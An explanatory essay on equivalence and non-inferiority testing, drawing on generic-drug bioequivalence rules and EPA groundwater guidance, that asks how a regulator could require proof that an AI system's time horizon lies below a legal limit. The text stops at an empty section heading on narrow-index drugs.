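# Proving that an AI system is below a time-horizon limit: lessons from equivalence and non-inferiority testing

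## Two ways to test a system against a limit

Equivalence and non-inferiority tests are statistical methods for showing that a quantity lies inside a limit. Regulators use them when they want positive evidence that a product is close enough to another, or that a harmful quantity is low enough, rather than just a lack of evidence to the contrary. The best-known example is generic drugs. A firm that wants to sell a copy of a medicine must show that the body's exposure to the copy is between 80% and 125% of its exposure to the original. If the study is too small to show this, the copy fails, even if the data contain no sign of a difference.

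AI developers do not face a test like this, but suppose a law set a limit of four hours on a system's 50% time horizon. Researchers now use this measure for AI systems, and it is roughly the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. A regulator could allow a system unless somebody showed that its horizon was above four hours, or block it until the developer showed that its horizon was below four hours. Drug regulators have required the second, stricter kind of proof for decades, and some water regulators require it too. Could a regulator require it for time horizons, and how strong would the developer's proof be?

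### Who has to prove what

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that is assumed true until the data reject it. Whoever needs the claim rejected must supply the data, so the choice of null hypothesis decides who carries the burden of proof. Let h be a system's true horizon and L the limit. Under the presumed-below rule, the null hypothesis is h ≤ L, and the regulator must prove a breach. Under the presumed-above rule, the null hypothesis is h ≥ L, and the firm must prove compliance.

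Speed limits show how much the presumption matters. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the intergovernmental body that harmonises measurement rules, gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. For the police to be 99.9% sure that a car broke a limit of 100 km/h, the radar has to read about 107 km/h. If drivers instead had to prove with the same certainty that they kept under the limit, they would need a reading of about 94 km/h or lower. A driver with a reading of 97 km/h would therefore get a ticket under the presumed-above rule but not under the presumed-below rule.

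Either rule can lead to two kinds of error. Consumer's risk is the chance that a product outside the limit passes, and producer's risk is the chance that a product inside the limit fails. OIML points out that, with a given measuring instrument, a regulator can lower one risk only by raising the other. A more precise instrument lowers both. A test at the usual 5% error rate caps only one of these risks. Under the presumed-above rule it caps the consumer's risk, so a system at or over the limit passes at most 5% of the time. Under the presumed-below rule it caps the producer's risk, and a system just over the limit passes about 95% of the time, however precise the measurement is.

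A regulator can apply both rules with a confidence interval, which runs from a lower bound to an upper bound and contains the values that the data do not reject at a stated error rate. A lower bound above the limit shows a breach, and an upper bound below the limit shows compliance. With a 5% error rate at each end, the upper bound falls below the true value in about one study in twenty.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses both comparisons on the same groundwater, depending on what it already has reason to believe about contamination. According to EPA's *Unified Guidance* (2009), while a site operator is watching for contamination, only a lower bound above the legal standard counts as evidence of a violation. Once the site is under clean-up, the upper bound has to fall below the standard. *Project Life Cycle Stages*, guidance from ITRC, a coalition of US state regulators, explains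 that by then the groundwater is presumed to be contaminated, and a facility should not leave the clean-up programme without sufficient evidence to the contrary.

One of EPA's worked examples has three wells, four samples from each, and an illustrative standard of 7 parts per billion for the pesticide aldicarb. Two wells average over 23, and their lower bounds of 17.3 and 22.0 show a violation. The third well averages 4.5 with a lower bound of 2.05, so there is no evidence that it breaks the standard. It would also pass the clean-up test, because the same formula gives an upper bound of just under 7. At an error rate of 1% instead of 5%, the upper bound rises to about 9.3. The well then fails the clean-up test, although its average is far below the standard, because four samples are too few to estimate the average precisely.

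### Why a failure to find a breach proves little

A result is "non-significant" when the data do not reject the null hypothesis at the chosen error rate. People often read this as proof that the null hypothesis is true. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to the medical habit of calling such trials "negative", since they usually show only a lack of evidence of a difference.

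Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding varices, octreotide and sclerotherapy. The trialists calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left them a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

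A mistake of this kind long delayed recognition that clot-dissolving drugs work after a heart attack. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of these drugs (mostly streptokinase), only five of which found a statistically significant effect. The pooled results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

A conventional significance test can provide evidence only against its null hypothesis, as Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a test can show that any difference is too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends testing for this, which requires someone to specify in advance the size of difference that matters. A legal limit on a time horizon would set that size.

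The same caution applies when a developer fails the test. Under the presumed-above rule, an upper bound over the limit does not show that the system is dangerous. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, explained that a drug study that does not reject non-equivalence has not shown non-equivalence, and that a further study of the same two products could still establish that they are equivalent. The developer can likewise collect more data.

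So the choice of rule does not depend on statistics alone. Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence in its favour, but they doubted that absence of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. The case for the presumed-above rule rests on a similar judgement, that wrongly passing a system would be worse than wrongly holding one back.

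### What a time horizon measures

The most widely used horizon figures come from METR, a research non-profit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon by human working time. METR times skilled people on a fixed set of tasks, its task suite, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs the AI system on the same tasks and works out how the system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a 50% horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which is about as long as a person takes to look up a fact on the web.

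A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes a person, though many people take it to mean that the system can work alone for two hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time the AI itself takes plays no part in the estimate, and METR adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, also warns against reading the horizon as a length of unattended work. A developer therefore could not meet a four-hour limit by switching its system off after three hours and fifty-nine minutes, because the system might finish a task in one hour that takes a person eight, and that task would still count as eight hours.

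"Half the time" describes an average across tasks, and a system's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long a capable newcomer would take. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

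### An invented case: three hours against a limit of four

Suppose the legal limit on a system's 50% time horizon is 4 hours. A developer tests a new system and estimates its time horizon at 3 hours, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 6 hours and a 5% error rate at each end.

Under the presumed-below rule, the regulator looks at the lower bound. It is 1.5 hours, well below the four-hour limit, so the data don't show a breach and the system passes. Under the presumed-above rule, the regulator looks at the upper bound, which is 6 hours. The data are compatible with a horizon of five or six hours, so the developer has not shown that the system is below four, and the system is held back. Both decisions follow correctly from the same data, which don't settle whether the system is below the limit.

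An interval can lie in three places relative to a limit, and the rules disagree in only one of them.

| Outcome | Example interval, limit 4 hours | Presumed-below rule | Presumed-above rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown below | 2 to 3.5 hours | passes | passes |
| Shown above | 5 to 9 hours | fails | fails |
| Undecided | 1.5 to 6 hours | passes | fails |

OIML labels an interval that crosses the limit "conformity cannot be decided". It also describes a way to avoid this outcome, which it calls simple acceptance. This rule ignores the interval and passes anything whose measured value is inside the limit, so the system at 3 hours would pass. A reading close to the limit has about a 50% chance of leading to the wrong decision, so those who use simple acceptance usually also require the measurement to be reasonably precise.

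Precision is also where the two rules give a firm opposite incentives. Suppose the interval always runs from the estimate divided by k to the estimate multiplied by k. In the invented case k is 2; a careful test with many tasks might reach 1.25, and a crude one 4. Under the presumed-below rule a system fails only if its estimate is above 4k hours, and under the presumed-above rule it passes only if its estimate is below 4/k hours. If estimates scatter around the true horizon in the usual bell-shaped way on a logarithmic scale, the chances of passing are these:

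| Quality of the test | System truly at 6 hours, presumed-below rule | System truly at 3 hours, presumed-above rule |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (k = 1.25) | 9% | 68% |
| Middling (k = 2) | 75% | 17% |
| Crude (k = 4) | 88% | 10% |

The middle column shows the regulator's problem. A system with a time horizon 50% over the limit has a 9% chance of passing a careful test and an 88% chance of passing a crude one, so a firm that wants to pass does best to test as little as it can. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, found the same flaw in large projects that repeat scientific studies. Where organisers counted two non-significant results as a successful replication, "success" was virtually always achievable with small enough samples.

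The presumed-above rule reverses the incentive. The six-hour system passes less than 2% of the time at all three levels of precision, and a developer whose system is truly inside the limit gains the most from a better test. But even with the careful test, a system with a true horizon of 3 hours fails about one time in three, and an estimate of exactly 3 hours passes only if k is below about 1.33. A developer that cannot measure that precisely has to stay further below the limit. With the middling test, a system would need a true horizon of about 1.5 hours to have a 75% chance of passing, so a nominal four-hour limit would in effect be much lower.

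The discussion so far treats a worse test as a noisier one. A test can also be biased, with estimates that come out too low on average, and a confidence interval does not reveal that. OIML's procedures assume that the people measuring have already corrected for every significant systematic effect they know of. Such effects are easy to produce when testing AI systems. For example, METR checks after each evaluation whether the system had a large enough token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write while it works. A developer that set the budget too low would get a horizon that was too short, possibly with a narrow interval, and the system could pass under either rule.

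## Generic drugs: how the two one-sided tests work

A firm that wants to sell a generic copy of a medicine does not normally have to repeat the original's clinical trials if it shows that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers the drug into the bloodstream in about the same amount and at about the same speed. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) explains that, under US law, a copy is bioequivalent if the rate and extent of its absorption "do not show a significant difference" from the original's. Under a literal reading, a firm could meet that standard with a study that simply found no difference, and for years the usual analysis came close to allowing this. FDA now expects the firm to rule out every difference above a fixed size.

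### What the study measures

After someone swallows a tablet, the concentration of the drug in their blood rises to a peak and then falls. Researchers take a series of blood samples, plot the concentrations as a curve, and calculate two numbers for each person. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure to the drug, and the peak concentration (Cmax) depends largely on how quickly the body absorbs it. Researchers need both because a copy that dissolves too fast could match the original's total exposure but produce a much higher peak.

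Most studies use a crossover design, in which every volunteer takes both products. FDA recommends single doses, usually in healthy adults, with the order of the products chosen at random. In the standard two-period version, half the volunteers take the copy first and the other half take the original first. A gap between the two periods gives the first dose time to clear from the body. Some people absorb far more of a drug than others, but comparing the two products within each volunteer removes those differences from the comparison. If a drug stays in the body too long for a crossover to be practical, firms can give the two products to separate groups.

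The remaining variation is within one person, whose exposure to the same tablet can differ from day to day. Researchers express this as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. The worked examples below use a CV of 25%, which is on the high side, as FDA classes a drug as highly variable from 30%. If s is the within-person standard deviation and n is the number of volunteers, the standard error of the comparison between the two products is s√(2/n), so a firm needs four times as many volunteers to halve it.

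### The older method: test for a difference, then check power

In the 1980s the standard analysis, which Schuirmann called the power approach, started with an ordinary significance test of the null hypothesis that the copy and the original gave the same average exposure. The copy failed if the test found a significant difference at the 5% level. If the test found none, the study might still have been too small to detect a real difference. Statisticians therefore also estimated the study's power, the chance that the test would have found a difference as large as the limit if there had been one. If the estimated power was at least 80%, they took the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equivalence.

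Checking power can favor a less precise study. In Schuirmann's example, the limit is a difference of 20 units in either direction, and the study has about 12 volunteers. Suppose the study finds a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6. The difference is less than two standard errors, so it is not significant. The estimated power is just above 80%, so the copy passes. If a more precise study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference is five standard errors, which is highly significant, and the copy fails. Yet the more precise study is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

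Once a study is precise enough to reach 80% power, any further gain in precision means that a smaller observed difference will fail the copy. Schuirmann calculated that in a very precise study, where the distance between the two limits was 16 times the standard error, a copy would almost never pass if its true difference was only about 60% of the limit. A firm therefore did best with a study that just reached 80% power.

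The power approach also failed to cap the consumer's risk at a known level. The chance that a copy exactly at the limit would pass depends on the study's true precision, which nobody knows exactly. At worst, the chance was about 6% for a study of 12 volunteers and about 12% for one of roughly 100, and this maximum approaches 20% as studies grow larger. Many users believed the chance was 5%, because the significance test ran at 5%, while others believed it was 20%, because the required power was 80%. Schuirmann showed that both beliefs were generally wrong.

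### Making non-equivalence the null hypothesis

The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the two products are not equivalent, and the firm has to reject it.

Analysts first take logarithms of the AUC and Cmax values. Exposure data usually have a long tail of high values, and on a log scale they look more like the bell-shaped curve that the tests assume. Logs also turn ratios into differences, which are easier to test. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (Li, Sinks and colleagues, 2023) explains that comparing average logs amounts to comparing geometric means, which are good estimates of the typical (median) exposure. The usual limits on the ratio of copy to original are 0.80 and 1.25. On the log scale these become −0.223 and +0.223, the same distance on either side of zero.

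Let δ be the true difference between the copy's average log exposure and the original's. The null hypothesis is that

δ ≤ −ln 1.25 or δ ≥ ln 1.25.

In words, the null hypothesis is that the copy delivers either too little of the drug or too much. TOST tests these two claims separately. Let d be the difference observed in the study, and SE its standard error.

- To reject "too low", the firm needs a large value of t(low) = (d + 0.223) / SE.
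- To reject "too high", it needs a large value of t(high) = (0.223 − d) / SE.

Each statistic is the number of standard errors between the observed difference and one of the limits. The copy passes only if both statistics exceed a critical value, which each would exceed by chance 5% of the time if the true difference were exactly at its limit. The critical value depends on the size of the study, and is 1.72 for a crossover with 24 volunteers and 1.81 for one with 12.

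A 90% confidence interval for δ gives a simpler way to apply the same rule. With 24 volunteers, the interval runs from d − 1.72 × SE to d + 1.72 × SE. Its lower end is above −0.223 exactly when t(low) is above 1.72, and its upper end is below +0.223 exactly when t(high) is above 1.72. So the copy passes both tests exactly when the whole interval lies between those limits. Converted back from logs, the interval for the ratio must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

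Both verdicts in Schuirmann's example now change. The imprecise study, with a difference of 10 and a standard error of 6, has a 90% interval from about −0.9 to 20.9, which extends past the limit of 20, so the copy fails. The precise study has an interval from 6.4 to 13.6, so the copy passes.

FDA recommended TOST in 1992, and the 90% interval has been its usual criterion since. FDA's draft *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) repeated the rule and applied it to the ratio of geometric means. The final version, issued in May 2026, replaced guidance from 2001. FDA's notice of the change (2026) listed revisions to areas such as sample size, outliers and highly variable drugs, but none to the basic interval rule. The companion guidance on study design, finalised at the same time, recommends the same average-based approach for ordinary crossover studies.

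### Three studies of a drug with 25% variation

Suppose a firm runs a crossover with 24 volunteers, the within-person CV is 25%, and the copy's average exposure is 0.95 of the original's. A CV of 25% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.246 on the log scale, so the standard error is 0.246 × √(2/24), or 0.071. The log of 0.95 is −0.051, which makes t(low) about 2.42 and t(high) about 3.86. Both are above the critical value of 1.72, so the copy passes. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.84 to 1.07.

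The table compares this study with two others. In one, the observed ratio is 0.90 instead of 0.95. In the other, the ratio is still 0.95 but there are only 12 volunteers.

| Volunteers | Observed ratio | 90% interval | t(low) and critical value | TOST | Power approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.95 | 0.84 to 1.07 | 2.42, needs 1.72 | passes | passes |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.797 to 1.02 | 1.66, needs 1.72 | fails | passes |
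| 12 | 0.95 | 0.79 to 1.14 | 1.71, needs 1.81 | fails | fails |

The study with an observed ratio of 0.90 fails TOST because the bottom of its interval is 0.797, slightly below the limit of 0.80. The copy would have passed under the power approach, because the difference is not significant and the estimated power is about 85%. With 26 volunteers and the same ratio and variation, the bottom of the interval would have been 0.801, and the copy would have passed TOST too.

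With 12 volunteers the copy fails, even though its observed ratio is the same as in the study that passed. The confidence interval now includes ratios below 0.80, so the firm has not ruled out a copy that delivers too little of the drug. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, because the observed difference is only about half a standard error. A regulator that relied on that test without checking power would have approved the copy. The power approach would also have caught the problem, since the estimated power is only about 50%.

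In a smaller study, the observed ratio thus has to be closer to 1 for the copy to pass. With 24 volunteers and 25% variation, it has to fall between about 0.90 and 1.11. With 12, it has to fall between 0.96 and 1.04. Even a copy whose true ratio is exactly 1 passes only about 84% of the time with 24 volunteers and about 35% with 12.

The 2022 draft told firms to enrol enough volunteers for a power of at least 80%, where power is the chance that the copy passes TOST. To calculate that number before enrolling anyone, a firm has to assume a true ratio and a level of variation. With a ratio of 0.95 and 25% variation, 24 volunteers give a 74% chance of passing and 28 give 81%, so the firm would need 28. A wrong guess about variation can make the study fail. The firm bears that loss, and patients are still protected because TOST keeps the chance of passing a copy that isn't equivalent to at most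 5%, whatever the size of the study.

### Why two tests at 5% do not add up to 10%

Running two tests usually gives two chances of a false positive. If each test has a 5% chance of one, the total risk for a regulator who runs both seems closer to 10%.

The consumer's risk is at most 5% in total because a copy has to pass both tests. A copy whose true ratio is 0.80 or lower passes the test against "too low" at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the test against "too high" as well cannot raise its chance of approval. The same argument works, with the tests swapped, for a copy whose true ratio is 1.25 or higher.

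Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applies the framework to generic drugs. The null hypothesis is a union of claims, any one of which would make the copy unacceptable, and the firm has to reject them all. Each claim can be tested at 5% however many there are, so a firm that has to pass on both AUC and Cmax runs four one-sided tests at 5% each. The extra tests give a good copy more ways to fail.

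In the more familiar situation, a single success out of several tests is enough, so errors accumulate. Berger and Senn (2014) point out in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* that each test must then use a significance level below 5% to keep the total error rate at 5%.

The same reasoning explains why the test uses a 90% interval, although most medical papers report 95%. A 90% interval has a 5% error rate at each end. If the true ratio is exactly 0.80, the copy can pass only when the interval lies entirely above 0.80, which happens 5% of the time. When the interval lies entirely below 0.80, the copy correctly fails.

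This depends on the interval having equal error rates at each end, as Li and colleagues emphasise. A valid 90% interval could lie entirely above the true value 9% of the time and entirely below it 1% of the time. A copy with a true ratio of 0.80 would then have a 9% chance of passing.

Some statisticians have found it untidy that a 5% test goes with a 90% interval, and Li and colleagues describe a debate over whether the match is more than an algebraic coincidence. Berger and Hsu show how to construct 95% intervals that correspond to 5% equivalence tests. A simple way is to take the 90% interval and, if it does not include a ratio of 1, stretch it until it does. If the true ratio is below 1, the stretched interval can miss it only by lying entirely above it, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the reverse holds for a true ratio above 1. The equivalence limits always include 1, so stretching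 the interval never changes whether a copy passes. A regulator can therefore describe the same rule with a 90% or a 95% interval.

When a study is imprecise, the true chance that a copy at the limit passes TOST falls well below 5%, and good copies fail more often than a 5% error rate requires. In an example from Schuirmann, the limits are only four standard errors apart, and two identical products would pass less than 25% of the time.

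Hauck and Anderson had proposed a rival test that passes more copies. Each one-sided test gives a p-value, which is smaller when the evidence against "too low" or "too high" is stronger. Their test uses the difference between these two p-values as the overall p-value. Schuirmann objected that an inadequate study can produce a small difference. If the p-values are 0.44 and 0.40, the study has ruled out neither "too low" nor "too high", but the difference is 0.04 and the copy passes at the 5% level. TOST uses the larger p-value, 0.44, so the copy fails. Schuirmann thought a compromise between the two tests might work best for moderately imprecise studies, but he insisted that an inadequate study should have no chance of showing equivalence.

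A limit on time horizons would need only one of the two tests. A regulator that wants to keep a system's horizon under four hours has no reason to object to a very short one, so the developer would only have to reject the hypothesis that the horizon is four hours or longer. Only the upper end of the previous section's invented 90% interval, 1.5 to 6 hours, would matter.

### Running the study again

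The 5% cap applies to each study separately. A firm can run another study if its copy fails, and if it needs only one pass, its chance of a false pass grows with each attempt. The intersection-union argument prevents this within a study, where both one-sided tests must pass, but not across studies. A copy exactly at the limit has a 95% chance of failing each study, so it has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of failing five independent studies in a row and a 23% chance of passing at least one. With 14 studies, the chance of at least one pass is just over half.

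The study that passes would also make the difference look smaller than it is. With 24 volunteers and 25% variation, a copy with a true ratio of 0.80 needs an observed ratio of about 0.90 or more to pass. A regulator who saw only that study would think the copy was about 10% below the original, when it was 20% below.

Repeating a failed study can be legitimate. With 24 volunteers, a copy with a true ratio of 0.95 has about a 74% chance of passing, and a second attempt raises its chance of at least one pass to 93%. A regulator that banned second attempts would keep many acceptable copies off the market. Repetition helps a clearly bad copy much less than a borderline one. If the true ratio is 0.75, each study has less than a 1% chance of passing, and five studies give about a 3% chance of at least one pass.

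To judge a pass, a regulator needs to know how many times the firm tried. Generic applicants used to submit the studies that met the criteria but typically not other studies of the same formulation, such as ones that failed, according to FDA's *Requirements for Submission of Bioequivalence Data* (2009). The 2009 rule requires them to submit all studies of the formulation. FDA's guidance on the rule says applicants can send either a complete report or a summary of each. The May 2026 guidance on study design repeats the requirement, specifies that it includes small pilot studies, and asks for the reasons for each failure.

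A regulator that has every study can judge a single pass alongside the other results. If a firm had planned five studies and analysed all 120 volunteers together, a copy at the limit would have had a 5% chance of passing. Four results near 0.80 and one near 0.90 would average well below 0.90, and the combined interval would probably extend below the lower limit.

A firm can also get extra chances within a single study. Suppose it tests 24 volunteers, finds that the copy fails, adds another 24 and analyses all 48 together. A copy at the limit would pass at least one of the two analyses about 8% of the time. Firms can enlarge a study partway through only if they fix the design in advance. The 2022 draft asked them to specify the number and timing of the interim analyses and the stopping rules before the study begins, and to show with published work or simulations that the overall error rate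 stays at 5%.

The 2009 rule covers only studies of the same formulation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2009) defines this as the formulation that the firm submits for approval, plus any with minor differences in ingredients or manufacture that are similar enough to bear on FDA's decision. A firm cannot hide a failed study by changing the formulation slightly. But a firm that tries five substantially different formulations, each exactly at the limit, has a 23% chance that at least one will pass, and it has to submit only the studies of that formulation and those similar to it. An AI developer could do something similar by retraining or adjusting a model until one version passed a time-horizon test, so a disclosure rule for AI would have to define which versions count as the same system.

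## Generic drugs: how the 80–125% interval was chosen and when it changes

The two one-sided tests keep the chance of passing a copy outside the limits at 5% or less, but a regulator still has to choose the limits. FDA's usual limits of 80% and 125% come from a medical judgement about how much a patient's exposure can safely differ and a convention for expressing that judgement on a log scale. FDA widens the limits for drugs whose absorption varies a lot from day to day and tightens them for drugs where a small error in dose is dangerous.

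### The 20% judgement

Public worry about generic drugs began in the early 1970s with reports of poisoning from digoxin, a heart drug. According to *Bioequivalence*, an article on the history of these tests, American doctors were prescribing more generic digoxin at the time, and a British company had changed its manufacturing process and accidentally increased the amount of drug its tablets delivered. Tablets with the same dose of the same drug could evidently deliver different amounts to the body, so regulators had to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

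FDA chose 20% because its medical experts decided that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration in either direction would not matter clinically, according to *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009). FDA's 2022 draft also attributes the limits to a clinical judgement about which products should not reach the market. *Individualizing therapy*, a review of ways to tailor drug treatment, calls the limits "conventionally established". None of these accounts bases the figure on an experiment in which a 20% difference proved harmless and a 25% difference did not. The experts made a single judgement for most drugs, although some drugs have much steeper dose-response curves than others.

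The clinical evidence came later and does not test the 20% figure directly. Davit and colleagues cite a comparison of 49,673 people taking brand-name or generic metoprolol, a heart drug, which found no difference in serious cardiovascular events. They also cite a small study of a health plan that switched 182 patients to generic warfarin, a blood thinner, and saw no significant change in how their blood clotted. However, some of 975 Israeli patients needed higher doses after a similar switch. All these studies compared generics as sold, and most generics deliver within a few per cent of the original's exposure. The studies therefore offer some reassurance about the approval system as a whole, but little evidence about what would happen to patients whose generic delivered 20% less.

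### Judging individuals instead of averages

FDA's early tests looked for a difference between averages. The 75/75 rule instead requires that more than 75% of volunteers have an exposure to the copy within 25% of their own exposure to the original. The rule doesn't separate differences between the products from ordinary variation within each person, although it sounds closer to what a patient cares about.

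Suppose volunteers take the same tablet twice and their within-person variation is 25%, as in the previous section's examples. Only about 53% of them would have a ratio between 0.75 and 1.25, so the tablet would probably fail a comparison with itself. An identical copy would probably meet the rule only if the variation were below about 16%. Enrolling more volunteers does not help, because the rule depends on the spread of individual results, which a larger study does not reduce.

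The problem shows up in marketed drugs. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* covers three generics for each of 14 drugs and includes 1,950 individual comparisons. On average, 16% of people had total exposures outside the 25% band and 32% had peak concentrations outside it. Under the 75/75 rule, 79% of the drugs passed on total exposure but only 36% on peak concentration. Peak concentration varies more within a person, so such a rule would fail more products on peak concentration even if the copies were perfect.

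### Why 80% goes with 125%

FDA's 1992 guidance used 80–125%, rather than the 80–120% that "20% in either direction" literally means, because it analysed exposure on a log scale. An FDA advisory committee had recommended in 1991 that studies compare the ratio of the two averages, not the difference between them, according to a post on a forum for bioequivalence specialists (Mahmoud, 2022, *New guidance on Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*).

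Davit and colleagues give a pharmacological reason for working with ratios. Total exposure is

AUC = (F × D) / (V × K),

where F is the fraction of the dose absorbed, D is the dose, V is the volume through which the drug spreads, and K is the rate at which the body removes it. If a copy's absorbed fraction is 10% lower, a person's exposure falls by 10% whatever their V and K, whereas the fall in absolute units differs from person to person. Taking logs turns the multiplication into addition, which is the form that the standard analysis assumes.

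Limits of 80% and 120% are asymmetric on a ratio scale. A copy that delivers 1.22 times the original's exposure would fail, but if the two drugs swapped roles, the ratio would be 0.82, which would pass. To make the result the same either way, FDA requires that the copy deliver no more than 20% less than the original, and the original no more than 20% less than the copy. The second condition puts the upper limit at 1/0.80, or 125%.

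FDA could also have made the interval symmetrical by keeping the upper limit at 120% and raising the lower one to 1/1.20, or about 83%, which would have been slightly stricter. Instead it kept the familiar 80% and raised the upper limit to 125%, so a copy may deliver up to 25% more than the original although the experts' judgement was about a 20% difference. The rough size of the margin thus came from medical judgement, but its exact upper limit was a matter of convention.

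### How close approved generics are

Davit and colleagues point out that a generic whose true exposure is 20% below or 25% above the original's would almost always fail, because the whole confidence interval has to fit inside the limits. Many people wrongly think FDA allows differences that large. The paper cites an estimate that products whose averages differ by more than 12–13% are unlikely to pass.

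One review examined what passes in practice by collecting 2,070 single-dose studies of oral generics that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007. Each study had between 12 and 170 volunteers.

| | Total exposure (AUC) | Peak concentration (Cmax) |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio of copy to original | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average difference, ignoring direction | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Studies with a difference below 10% | 97.6% | 91.5% |
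| Range of ratios | 0.86–1.16 | 0.83–1.18 |

These average differences are the ones in the abstract. The results section has 3.2% and 4.6%, which leaves the picture unchanged.

The sample contains only studies that passed. They predate the 2009 rule on disclosing failures, so Davit and colleagues could not compare them with failed studies, and the figures probably understate how far apart the products were across all the studies that firms ran. Chance, however, makes products look further apart than they are. If a firm tested two identical products in 30 volunteers with 15% within-person variation, the observed averages would still typically differ by about 3%, so much of the gap in the table may be sampling noise.

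The interval rule does not fully explain why the copies are so close to the original drugs. An earlier FDA review of 224 studies behind generics approved between 1984 and 1986, before the agency recommended two one-sided tests, found an average difference in total exposure of about 3.5%. Generic manufacturers try to match a known product, and most of them get well inside the margin. The exact limit matters mainly for the minority that do not, and for drugs that are hard to measure precisely.

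In 49 of the studies, the generic's total exposure differed from the original's by more than 10%. Davit and colleagues looked for inactive ingredients that might explain the differences and found none. But most of the 39 drugs in those studies were already known to be highly variable.

### Wider limits for highly variable drugs

When a drug is highly variable (30% or more within the same person), even a perfect copy can fail. With 50% variation and an ordinary crossover study of 24 volunteers, an observed ratio of 1 would have a 90% interval from 0.79 to 1.26, and the copy would fail because the interval extends beyond the 0.80–1.25 limits. If the true ratio was 0.95, a firm would need about 98 volunteers for an 80% chance of passing at 50% variation, compared with 28 at 25% variation.

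FDA's alternative is to scale the limit to the original drug's own variation. Volunteers take the original at least twice, which shows how much their exposure differs between two doses of the same product. Let s be the original's within-person standard deviation on the log scale, and δ the true difference in average log exposure, as before. In FDA's 2022 draft, the null hypothesis is

δ² / s² ≥ θ, where θ = (ln 1.25 / 0.25)² ≈ 0.80.

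The firm must reject this hypothesis at the 5% level by showing that a 95% upper bound for δ² − θs² is zero or lower. In effect, the limits on δ become ±0.89 × s, so they are wider when the original drug is more variable.

| Original's within-person variation | Effective limits on the true ratio |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 80–125% |
| 30% | 77–130% |
| 40% | 71–141% |
| 50% | 66–152% |

Two further conditions restrict the wider limits. First, a firm may use scaling only if its study's estimate of s is at least 0.294 (the switch-over value), which corresponds to 30% variation. FDA's May 2026 guidance on study design applies this condition to each measure separately, so a firm may scale the limit for peak concentration and still have to meet the 80–125% limits for total exposure. Second, the observed ratio must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. These values come from the 2022 draft. FDA's *Statistical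 Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence; Guidance for Industry; Availability* (2026), the notice that announced the final version, mentions additional detail on scaling but no change to the values.

The constraint on the observed ratio is weaker than it looks because it applies to the estimate, not the confidence interval. Suppose a drug has 50% variation, a copy's true ratio is exactly 1.25, and 36 volunteers each take both products twice. The observed ratio will be 1.25 or lower about half the time, and the copy will pass nearly that often. Under the ordinary rule, it would pass at most 5% of the time.

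The limits jump from 80–125% to 77–130% as soon as the estimate of s crosses the switch-over value, which creates another problem. If a drug's true variation is just under 30%, the estimate will be above the switch-over value in many studies and the wider limits will apply. A copy with a true ratio of 1.25 then has more than a 5% chance of passing. FDA faced a related problem in its 2001 guidance on another scaled method. It let firms use either formula near the changeover and estimated that the error rate would rise to about 6.5% over a small range.

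European regulators allow less widening than the FDA. According to iFeed's *Domain 02 · foundation · bioequivalence* (2026), a secondary reference site, the European Medicines Agency lets firms widen the limits only for peak concentration, and never beyond 69.84–143.19%. The FDA's formula reaches that width at about 42% variation and keeps widening the limits as variation rises.

### Why scaling can be reasonable

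Davit and colleagues defend scaling by arguing that highly variable drugs generally have a wide therapeutic window (a broad range of doses that are both safe and effective). Patients already take the original, and doctors know that it works despite the variation between doses. With 50% variation, two doses of the same original produce exposures that differ by a factor of about 1.6 or more half the time. FDA's 2001 guidance recommended that the difference between copy and original not be much larger than the difference between two doses of the original.

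A reasonable objection to scaling is that the original's safety record supports it only indirectly. Day-to-day swings average out over a long course of treatment, but a copy that delivers 25% less does so every day, and a patient who tolerates the swings could still be harmed by the lasting shift. FDA's limit on the observed ratio partly addresses this by excluding copies with a large apparent shift, however variable the original is.

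### Tighter limits for narrow-index drugs

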